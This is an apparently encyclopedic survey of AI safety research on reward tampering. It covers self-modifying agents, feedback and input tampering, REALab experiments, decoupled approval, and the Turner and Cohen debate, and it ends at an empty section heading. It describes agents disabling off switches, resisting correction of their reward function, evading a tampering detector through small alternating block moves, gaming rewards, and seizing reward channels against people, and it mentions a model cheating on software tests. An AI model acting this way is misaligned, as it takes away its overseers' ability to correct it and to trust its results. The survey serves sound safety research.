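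The second assumption is that the reward function is uninformative, meaning that the agent can't learn anything from its settings about what will happen in the world. Suppose a delivery robot's user lowers the reward for one route only when the road is flooded. If the robot changes that reward and the user changes it back, the robot learns that the road is clear. A considering agent could therefore have a reason to tamper just to see how the user reacts. Claim 3 doesn't need this assumption if the ignoring agent also plans as if it will never see later versions of the reward function.

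The third assumption is that the reward function is state-based, meaning it scores the state of the world and not its own future settings. Omohundro gives an extreme counterexample, a utility function that counts how long the stored utility function has the value zero. An agent would best satisfy this function by overwriting it with zero. A bonus for accepting updates from the user would also break the assumption, since the agent could earn the bonus by provoking updates.

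Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions often won't hold completely and recommend checking them case by case. Privacy seems especially hard to guarantee for an agent whose developers inspect it and act on what they find.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, while designing agents called Gödel machines. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change would be useful. Schmidhuber's solution was to make the machine evaluate changes to its utility function using its current one.

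In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey considered agents that learn their goals. According to the essay *Value learners and wireheading*, such an agent has several candidate utility functions, assigns a probability to each, and updates the probabilities by fixed rules. Its goal can therefore change as it learns. It scores each possible future using the probabilities it would have in that future.

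In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied agents that can alter their own inputs and whose code is part of the environment. They found that a reward-maximising agent behaves much like one that only tries to survive. They also discussed agents that judge the future by their present utility function. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proved that such an agent will not modify itself if it accepts only modifications that are strict improvements.

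Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three ways an agent might evaluate its future:

| Agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it expects to follow | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future | Caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Present | Damaging itself |
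| Realistic | The one it has now | Future | Resisting modification |

A hypothetical chess program has a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. A hedonistic agent would make this change because, with a discount factor of 0.99, its expected total would then be 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the maximum. After that, its chess moves would no longer affect its score. At worst, it would act only to survive and keep its perfect score.

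A realistic agent, which corresponds to the considering agent in the 2021 work, would leave the bug alone because it predicts that the change would make it play badly, and its present utility function rewards winning. The 2016 paper proves that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it switches to will still choose the best actions according to the original utility function. This proof covers every optimal policy, while Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy never self-modifies.

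An ignorant agent gives the same score to two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent, so it might damage its own hardware. The 2016 paper treats this as a fault. In the rocks and diamonds example, the ignoring agent also disregards how plans modify it, and this lets the user correct it.

Realistic agents have problems besides resisting correction. An agent that learns its values by updating its utility function may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because exploration usually lowers the expected score.

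### Agents that make small mistakes

The 2016 proof assumes that the agent always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount, ε. After t steps in which such an agent could modify itself, the most it can lose in future value is approximately

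min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

Because of discounting, the agent can accept larger losses the further away they are. It may accept a modification that loses it L at step t if the discounted loss, γᵗ⁻¹L, is no more than ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss reaches 1 after about 460 steps. After about 920 steps it reaches 100, which is all the value the agent could obtain. With γ = 0.9, the agent could lose everything in fewer than 70 steps.

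Other kinds of error don't grow this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, the corresponding bound is about 2 out of 100, however much time has passed. Wrong beliefs about the environment can cause much larger losses, but the ability to self-modify doesn't increase them.

These are worst-case results for agents that can change anything about themselves at any time. Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this badly. But planners with learned models make mistakes, so the 2016 proof can't guarantee that a real agent will keep its original goal.

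### Model-free agents

According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), current-reward optimisation is easiest to build when the agent knows the settings of its reward function. A planner can then apply those settings to each state it imagines. Using a learned reward model doesn't guarantee current-reward optimisation. If the model learns to predict observed rewards from data that include tampering, it may correctly predict that tampering yields high reward. A planner that uses it would then behave like a standard agent.

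Model-free agents are a bigger problem because they don't record the states that contributed to a Q-value, so they can't rescore those states with the present reward function.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe one way around this in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They used a version of rocks and diamonds in which the agent can push words around to change what the game rewards. The game starts by rewarding diamonds, but there are more rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to change the rule and collect rocks. The researchers gave another agent one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds, and the current rule decided which one it maximised. This agent did not tamper. It observed less reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds. The method worked because the researchers knew in advance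 what quantities the reward could depend on. This is much harder to know for a task such as pleasing a user.

### What agents learn when someone overrides them

Some model-free methods ignore certain kinds of interference without any special design. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what happens when the action an agent carries out differs from the one its policy chose, perhaps because a supervisor stepped in. They compared three methods that use the same basic update:

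Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The methods differ in the next action, a′, that they use to estimate future reward:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest Q-value.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually took place, including any override.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa therefore learn as if nobody will override their future actions. Langlois and Everitt prove that, with a lookup table and enough experience of every action in every state, both learn the values that would be correct without overrides. Empirical Sarsa doesn't always converge, but when it does, its values account for future overrides.

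The researchers then tested these methods and evolution strategies, which adjust a policy using only its total reward, on two small grids. In one grid, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but this makes many of its later moves random.

| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
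|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

None of the methods did what a designer would want in both grids. The agents that left the off switch alone also failed to anticipate the whisky's effects. A designer can avoid this trade-off in some cases by changing what the agent records. If a Q-learning agent records the move it chose while drunk, instead of the random move it made, it treats the whisky's effects as part of how the world works and learns to avoid the whisky.

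Whether a learning algorithm ignores overrides depends on which next action its update uses. Earlier researchers had suggested that Q-learning ignores them because it is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. But virtual Sarsa is on-policy and also ignores them.

A third test involved a supervisor who checks the agent in a simulation. The agent can do a task in the simulation or in reality, and in both places it can exploit a flaw in the reward function. In reality, doing the task as intended earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. In the simulation, the same actions earn 0 and 1. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor ends the real task and the agent gets −3.

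Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw both there and in the simulation, so the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa stayed in the simulation and exploited the flaw there. The agent trained with evolution strategies behaved as intended in the simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the best choices, despite earning the least reward, because they reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

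Partly because of these results, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally be an ignoring method and that some forms of Sarsa may naturally be considering ones. But being an ignoring method doesn't protect Q-learning from reward tampering. A supervisor's override changes which action takes place, while tampering changes the reward, r, that goes into the update. Q-learning uses whatever reward it receives, so in rocks and diamonds it would learn, with enough exploration, to switch both numbers to +1. To prevent this, its rewards must also come from the present reward function.

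### A protected reward function can still be wrong

In the two versions of rocks and diamonds, the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the initial reward function. The word-pushing game starts with the correct rule, so an agent that follows it collects diamonds. The game with the user starts with the wrong numbers in the reward function, so a considering agent gathers rocks and avoids correction. Current-reward optimisation can remove the incentive to rewrite a reward function, but it doesn't correct a function that rewards the wrong things.

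Even with a correct reward function, an agent can get a high score from false information. The 2016 proof shows that the chess program won't replace its utility function, but it doesn't rule out the program tampering with the software that reports results. If the program changed that software to report a win after every game, its utility function would be unchanged and would score each false win as highly as a real one.

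## Protecting what the reward evaluator sees and learns from

The chess program that reports false wins leaves its utility function intact but feeds it bad information. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering. Their examples include a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

If people train the reward function, an agent can also interfere with the feedback they give it, which is called feedback tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant might get the user addicted to games, because a user with simple, predictable wants gives higher ratings.

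### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau modelled input tampering with a hypothetical device called the delusion box. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes the result. They considered how four kinds of agent would use it:

- A reinforcement learning agent would make the box report the highest reward, 1, at every step. It could leave the rest of its observations unchanged and still see its surroundings.
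- A goal-seeking agent, which succeeds when it observes a particular pattern, would fake the pattern if that were quicker than producing it.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by predicting its next observation, would replace the world with an easily predictable sequence.
- A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, would not use the box all the time, because fake observations reveal nothing about the world behind them.

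The reinforcement learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box a probability P and expects an average reward of r̄ without it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore prefers the box once

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If it earns 0.5 per step honestly, a probability of two thirds is enough. If it earns 0.9, it needs about 91%.

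### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues built the same problem into their rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent now sees only four squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each time it visits a special tile, it adds a fake diamond to one square of its view. The fake diamonds move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear. A standard agent gets the most reward by visiting the tile four times and then walking to the goal area, where it seems to see four diamonds.

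Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing the relationship between the observation and the features that matter for the task more than the designer intended. Holding a photograph in front of a camera is therefore tampering, even though the camera is working properly. An agent can still change its view by turning its head without tampering.

In this grid, the agent and the reward function use the same camera, which slightly weakens the agent's incentive to fool the reward function. If the agent covers the lens with fake diamonds, it can no longer see the real ones or anything else it might need to see. With separate cameras, it could fool the reward function and keep its own view clear.

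In principle, a reward function that receives the full history of actions and observations could prevent the trick. It could give reward only if the agent took one step up, moved right, and then stopped, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. But a designer who could write that rule could program the behaviour directly.

### Rewarding beliefs about the world

Hibbard's remedy, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, is to compute reward from the agent's learned model of the world and use its raw observations only as evidence for that model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that such a model depends on the agent's entire history, so the reward does too. For example, an agent that remembers taping a picture of a diamond to its lens can discount the diamond it sees.

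In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the switch's next position. It can observe the switch or overwrite that observation with any value. An agent that keeps observing gets three guesses in four right for certain and the other right half the time, for an average of 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its observations, it can only guess at random, and its average falls to 0.5. The agent's model predicts this drop, so the agent doesn't overwrite its observations.

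The argument depends on the agent needing new information. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would neither lose nor gain anything by blinding itself.

The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests writing it with descriptions, such as "John Smith is healthy", that the agent later matches to something in its model. A description may match nothing, or what it matches may change as the model develops.

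Hibbard's paper relies on two worked examples and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2013) reviewed the proposed solutions and concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving agents above a certain capacity. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the remedy needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as that it might shoot itself after mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

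### What the reward function needs from the belief state

Everitt and colleagues analyse when this remedy works. An agent's belief state is the summary of its history that it uses to predict what it will observe next. It may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. A belief-based reward function takes this summary as its input.

The belief state must first contain the relevant facts. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real diamonds only if their location could affect what the agent later observes. In the lens example it could, because a fifth picture clears the view and the agent might see the diamonds again.

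The reward function must also read the belief state correctly. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward is the first number. After further training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward would then fall from 0.9 to 0.1 even though the world and the agent's belief about it were unchanged, and the agent would get more reward by keeping the diamond out of the goal area.

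As with changes to the reward function, agents can respond to retraining of their model in two ways. A considering agent may try to prevent the retraining, or make sure it comes with a matching change to the reward function. An ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the model, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Even without retraining, the reward function may score some belief states incorrectly, and the agent can earn reward by getting into them. It might find an unusual situation that it represents accurately but that produces an internal pattern the reward function scores as success. Belief-based rewards therefore depend on designers being able to interpret a learned network's internal states, including states that never came up in testing.

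### Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions

Feedback tampering needs other remedies because it produces false information about what people want. One is direct learning, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown. The agent can't change what the designer intended, so it uses feedback only as evidence of that intent.

Suppose an agent thinks its user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. The user asks for diamonds, and the agent believes such requests are right 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user wants diamonds rises to 95%. If the agent forged the request, the probability should stay at 50%, because the agent could have forged the same message whatever the user wanted.

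The agent gets this right only if it has an accurate likelihood function, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback for each possible intended reward. If the function treats a forged request as genuine, the agent can benefit from forging one. Kumar and colleagues explain that the agent can't learn this function from data because it never observes the intended reward. The designer has to supply the function. Designers commonly assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this assumption doesn't account for feedback that the agent has corrupted.

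Counterfactual reward functions avoid this problem. The agent predicts what its reward function would have been if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and optimises that function. In rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by manipulating the real user, because the manipulation wouldn't have happened under the safe policy.

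This requires a safe policy that hardly influences the user, and a feedback process that the agent can learn and that works the same way in the real and imagined cases. For both methods, Everitt and colleagues also need versions of the three assumptions they made for current-reward optimisation. Both methods can take a lot of computation.

### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that treats each observed reward as evidence about which of several candidate utility functions is right. One of the paper's chess examples shows that this isn't enough to prevent wireheading.

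The agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It has two candidate utility functions:

| Candidate | Probability | Utility of neutral position | Utility of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

The agent can also set its reward sensor to read 1. If it does this and loses, it will observe a reward of 1 for a loss, which is consistent only with candidate 2. It will then conclude that candidate 2 is right and that losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent plans to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, such an agent values actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

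The constraint compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true utility of s, according to its current beliefs about the candidates. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. In the example, the agent is certain to observe a 1 if it loses and tampers, but gives only a 1/3 chance that losing is really worth 1. The constraint therefore rules the plan out. An honest loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

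The constraint still lets the agent learn. Everitt and Hutter use the example of looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change someone's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like holding up a picture of milk while looking in the fridge.

The experiment tested the method on a toy problem with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor conditions. The sensor could be honest, reverse the sign of the reward, or be stuck at −3 or +3. The agents could go to any state. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. The constrained agent chose among ten candidate utility functions, and under most settings the constraint allowed it to choose only states with an honest sensor.

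One advantage is that the designer doesn't need to list the ways of tampering. But the two predictions must already agree in all honest states. In the experiment, the agent worked out suitable probabilities for its candidates from two states that the researchers knew to be honest. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. And an action fails the test if there is any chance that it leads to a state where the predictions differ. Learned predictions are never exactly equal, so a practical version would need some tolerance, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how large it can be before the result fails.

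### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) change which action the feedback is about. A supervisor rates how good an action is in the current state, taking its later consequences into account. The agent can therefore set its discount factor to 0 and choose the action with the highest expected approval.

If the agent always asks about the action it is taking, it still has an incentive to tamper. Suppose working earns an approval of 1 and tampering earns 0, but tampering adds 10 to the number the agent receives. The agent observes 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers.

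With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks about the other. If the policy tampers half the time, the average corruption is 5, whichever action the agent asks about:

| Action in the question | Average feedback when the agent asks about the action it takes | Average feedback with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
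| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

The score for working is now 1 higher than the score for tampering, which is the true difference. Uesato and colleagues prove that, for policy-gradient methods, the average update is the same as with uncorrupted feedback.

Q-learning also needs a correction, because the policy changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers more and asks about tampering more, so its questions about tampering tend to receive the inflated answers. The correction gives larger updates to actions that the agent rarely asks about. In 100 runs of this example from random starting values, the Q-learning agent with decoupled approval and the correction preferred working at more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. Without the correction it did so in 15 runs, and without decoupling it did so in none.

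The proofs assume that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises only the feedback about itself, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. The proofs also require the supervisor to rate actions accurately, including actions the agent didn't take, whose results nobody has seen.

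### The REALab experiments

REALab is a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents a number, which the agent can change by pushing or carrying a block. Moving one block corrupts the feedback for a single step, and moving the other corrupts it from then on.

In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored number was ever wrong by more than 10. Their simulated supervisor was a value network trained on the true rewards, with no explicit penalty for tampering.

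| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

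The last agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often tampering happens by accident. The policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval matched that rate. However, most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from using approval rather than from decoupling it. Agents that looked only one step ahead tampered when a block was within reach, but didn't go looking for one. They also learned from a supervisor that already knew the long-run value of each action, and it would be hard for a person to provide that feedback over roughly 100 million steps.

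The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

In a second task, the researchers trained the supervisor to disapprove of tampering. Standard reinforcement learning agents tampered in 68% of episodes, while all the approval agents did so in 1% to 3%, with or without decoupling. Decoupling therefore seems most useful when the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering.

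REALab is also easier than many real settings. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent can do the tasks without noticing the blocks, whereas an assistant can't do its job without affecting its user. The blocks also can't permanently raise the feedback for only some actions, so the experiments don't test the kind of corruption most likely to defeat decoupled approval. Kumar and colleagues regard success in REALab as a minimum requirement and failure as a strong warning.

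### What each remedy leaves open

Several of these remedies remove the incentive to corrupt information but leave an incentive to collect it. With direct learning or a counterfactual reward function, the agent can do better by learning sooner what its user wants. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user by force. A ban on corrupting feedback wouldn't cover this, because the user's answers could be accurate. Hibbard also expects that agents with belief-based rewards may try to increase their ability to observe the world. With decoupled approval, the agent has less reason to do so, because it considers only the approval of its next action and gains nothing from what it might learn for later. But this method depends on the supervisor to disapprove of interrogation.

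The remedies also differ in whether a user can correct a mistake. A direct learner with a bad likelihood function may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An agent with a counterfactual reward function may ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy, even if it responds to a mistake the agent has just made. Decoupled approval has the opposite weakness, since the agent follows the supervisor's ratings even when they are wrong.

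None of them prevents accidental corruption. Uesato and colleagues also trained agents in REALab to imitate a demonstrator whose actions were stored in the blocks. These agents showed no sign of deliberate tampering, but their random movements often shifted a block, and the agents then learned from the wrong actions for the rest of the episode. One agent earned about half the return it got with secure feedback, and another earned about a quarter.

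Everitt and colleagues suggest combining methods so that an agent learns the intended reward from feedback but plans as if its learning process will never change, just as an ignoring agent plans as if its reward function will never change. The agent would then have no incentive to stop its user from replacing the learning process. If it started to pressure people for answers, the user could switch it to a process that always returns the current reward function, so it would gain nothing more by asking.

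## When learned values, and not reward, decide what the agent pursues

Current-reward optimisation and the remedies for corrupted feedback suit agents that choose plans by predicting their reward. An agent that can't run its reward function on imagined futures has to judge them with learned values. If those values are attached to diamonds or clean floors rather than to the reward signal, the agent has less reason to seize the signal, but it may have a reason to stop anyone from changing its values.

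### A planner and a process that edits its desires

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes (2021), divides a model-based agent into a planner, which acts on its desires, and a simple process Byrnes calls a demon, which edits them. The desires start out blank. The demon compares the reward that has just arrived with how much the planner desired what happened. If the planner gave a situation 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon adjusts the desires to reduce the difference.

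In reinforcement learning terms, the desires are the value function and the reward model, and the demon is the learning rule that updates them. The demon doesn't understand the world or know what the desires refer to, so it relies on rules of thumb. For example, it might raise or lower the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about when the surprise came. The resulting desires can be inconsistent, so that the same plan seems attractive or unattractive depending on how the planner thinks about it.

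The planner and the demon together tend to increase reward, but only the planner plans, and it pursues whatever its desires mark as good at the time. Byrnes calls this arrangement "just awful" for safety but expects people to try it. A powerful agent will have to learn its own world model, which will be a tangle of unlabelled concepts, and its goals have to refer to those concepts. The demon can connect the goals to the concepts even if nobody can interpret the concepts.

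### How much credit goes to reward itself

If the planner learns how it works, its world model will include the reward signal, and the demon could make that signal desirable too. Byrnes calls this desire a weak wireheading drive if the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, and a strong one if it wants nothing else. If pleasure is a fair stand-in for reward, which Byrnes doubts, nearly everyone has the weak drive and hardly anyone has the strong one.

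Timing makes a strong drive less likely. If the demon gives most of the credit to signals that come just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself comes too late to get much.

The order in which the agent learns also matters, because once a desire predicts a reward accurately, there is no error left to correct. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and relates it to blocking in animal learning, where an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light added later.

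For example, suppose the planner predicts reward by adding up the weights of the concepts it has in mind, and the demon divides each error equally among them. Eating candy gives a reward of 10, and a child who knows only about candy ends up with a weight of 10 on it. Years later, the child learns that a certain brain signal accompanies the taste and starts to think of both while eating. The error is then

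10 − (10 + 0) = 0

so the weight on the brain signal stays at 0. If the child had thought of both from the beginning, each would have ended up with a weight of 5.

This protection lasts only while the prediction is accurate. If a new kind of candy gives a reward of 12, the error is 2, and the demon adds 1 to each weight. The brain signal now has a weight of 1 and candy has a weight of 11, so the child has a weak wireheading drive.

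Byrnes therefore expects that if a robot comes to want its reward button, it will probably want other things as well. Those other desires offer some protection because they can outweigh its desire for the button. But even a weak desire for the button could lead the robot to seize it if doing so meant giving up little else it wants.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) makes a similar case for agents that don't plan with an explicit value function. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no reward.

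Turner argues that training doesn't usually produce such agents because reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. Someone who eats pizza with friends may have been thinking that the shop was nearby and that seeing them would be fun. The reward makes those thoughts more likely to guide similar decisions in future. The reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them.

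The same applies to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network has been representing trash and cans, so the presses strengthen trash-related computations. Later, the robot may work out what the button does and consider pressing it. It can predict that this would train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash, which is a bad plan by its present values because less trash would end up in cans. The robot behaves much like an agent with current-reward optimisation, although nobody designed it that way.

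Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects equally for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours pursuing reward, the goal and red objects alike. Similarly, evolution selected people for genetic fitness, yet few pursue it for its own sake.

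Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume the agent explores everything. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a highly rewarding drug on the other side of the world. A real robot won't meet the theorems' conditions because it would soon destroy itself if it tried every action.

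Exploration can still lead to the reward button. If the robot hits the button by accident early in training, the reward will make the robot more likely to press it again. Turner therefore recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

According to a 2023 note, the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, though Turner thought its main lessons apply more widely. Turner expects capable agents to value reward to some degree, but less than other things. Training on a broad range of tasks might make them value it more, because solving mazes and writing sonnets could both strengthen thinking about reward, while each strengthens its own skills only in its own setting. Turner guesses that most people who aren't very hungry would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. This would be awkward for the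 view that people mainly value the things that once brought reward, although pleasure and reward may not be the same thing.

### Cohen's argument that agents will intervene

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about agents that learn their goal from what they observe. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, by imagining a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so nobody has specified the goal badly.

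The agent can explain its past rewards with a distal model, in which its reward is the number on the box, or a proximal model, in which its reward is the number the camera records. Both fit the data perfectly as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

The agent can test its models of what determines reward by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which rules out the distal model. The agent's best plan is then to control what the camera sees and remove anything that might interfere, including people. Even when its reward is almost secure, the agent still benefits from reducing the risk of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter say that deploying a sufficiently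 advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

The argument has several assumptions:

- **Good hypotheses:** The agent is at least as good as people at working out where its reward might come from.
- **Rational testing:** It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it looks for information that is worth the cost.
- **An open mind:** It doesn't start out treating the proximal model as far less plausible than the distal one.
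- **Cheap tests:** It can find an inexpensive way to tell the models apart.
- **A feasible takeover:** Its actions are varied enough for it to secure the reward channel, and it can defeat people who try to stop it.

The value of testing depends on how plausible the agent finds the proximal model and how far ahead it plans. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step honestly, could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera if the proximal model is right, and would lose 1 unit of reward by testing. If it gives the proximal model a probability p and has N steps left, the test is worth about

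0.5pN − 1

If p is 1%, the test is worthwhile when more than 200 steps remain. If p is one in a billion, more than 2 billion steps must remain. Cohen thinks a chess program would be in the second situation, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler theory than one about a computer on Earth that simulates chess games and stores the results. A short planning horizon also makes testing less worthwhile, and Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents as one possible remedy.

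Designers might try to teach the agent that covering the camera with the paper earns no reward. They could cover the camera themselves during training and press a button to mark those readings as invalid. But the agent could then adopt a slightly different proximal model, in which its reward is whatever the camera records unless someone presses the button. Cohen suggests that designers might be able to make the proximal model so complicated that the agent ignores it, but presents this as a question for research.

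### The assumptions that divide them

Turner and Cohen can agree that advanced agents will understand where reward comes from and can find ways to test this with little effort. They disagree about whether what an agent finds determines what it pursues. Cohen treats reward as evidence about a goal that the agent is still learning, while Turner argues that reward changes the agent's goals and that an agent that already has goals needn't care what causes the changes.

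Suppose the trash robot doesn't know whether its reward depends on the trash or on the button. If it is trying to find out what to maximise, a test is useful. If it already wants trash in cans, the test tells it something about its training that may be of no use, and running the test might change its values. A perfectly rational robot could therefore decide not to test, so the assumption about rational testing may not hold.

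Cohen instead sees the disagreement as being about whether an agent keeps an open mind about its goal. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says that an agent that "just wants" to win at chess is the same as one almost certain that reward comes from winning at chess. Cohen accepts that narrow training could produce such an agent, but not that it could work for general tasks. An agent that plays one new video game after another, with 50 attempts at each, has to learn from the score what counts as success. It must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with the channel that delivers that observation. A chatbot that learns from users' praise could end up pursuing the words of praise themselves.

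This reply is most convincing for agents that continue to receive reward, or something similar, while they work. An agent that receives reward only in training, to adjust the network's weights, could pursue its learned goals in a new task without ever seeking reward. Cohen expects such agents to be less useful in some settings because they can't discover that they have misunderstood a new task. If so, developers have a commercial reason to build the kind of agent that Cohen's argument covers.

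Cohen also rejects the comparison with evolution, which is slow and can test a trait only in real lives. For instance, evolution hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a world model can invent situations in which a familiar goal and reward no longer coincide, and train the agent on them. That would make it harder for an agent to keep pursuing something that merely used to accompany reward.

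Slides by de Font Reaulx outline a position between the two, in which reward signals are observations about an underlying value and the agent pursues that value rather than the signals. The agent can also revise its values by reasoning, as when someone who wants a donut reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. This position doesn't remove Cohen's ambiguity, since the agent might still conclude that the signal itself is what's valuable.

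### Evidence from tests of tampering

Standard agents in REALab often tampered with their feedback, which shows that learned values can become attached to the reward channel. These agents could move the feedback blocks throughout training, so they had many chances to discover by accident that doing so increased their reward. Turner wants designers to prevent this situation.

The result is weaker evidence about an agent that has never touched its reward channel and infers from a world model that the channel exists. Turner and Cohen make different predictions about that agent. A good experiment would keep the channel out of reach during training, give the agent enough information to infer how the channel works, and then make the channel available. It would also need to offer the agent a choice between the reward and the task, because an agent may interfere with a channel for reasons other than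 wanting reward.

Language models raise the same difficulty. One reviewer of *Reward is not the optimization target* sees Claude Sonnet 3.7's cheating on software tests as a real example of reward-seeking, but a model that cheats to pass a test may be pursuing either the reward or only the passing result.

### Agents that protect their values from correction

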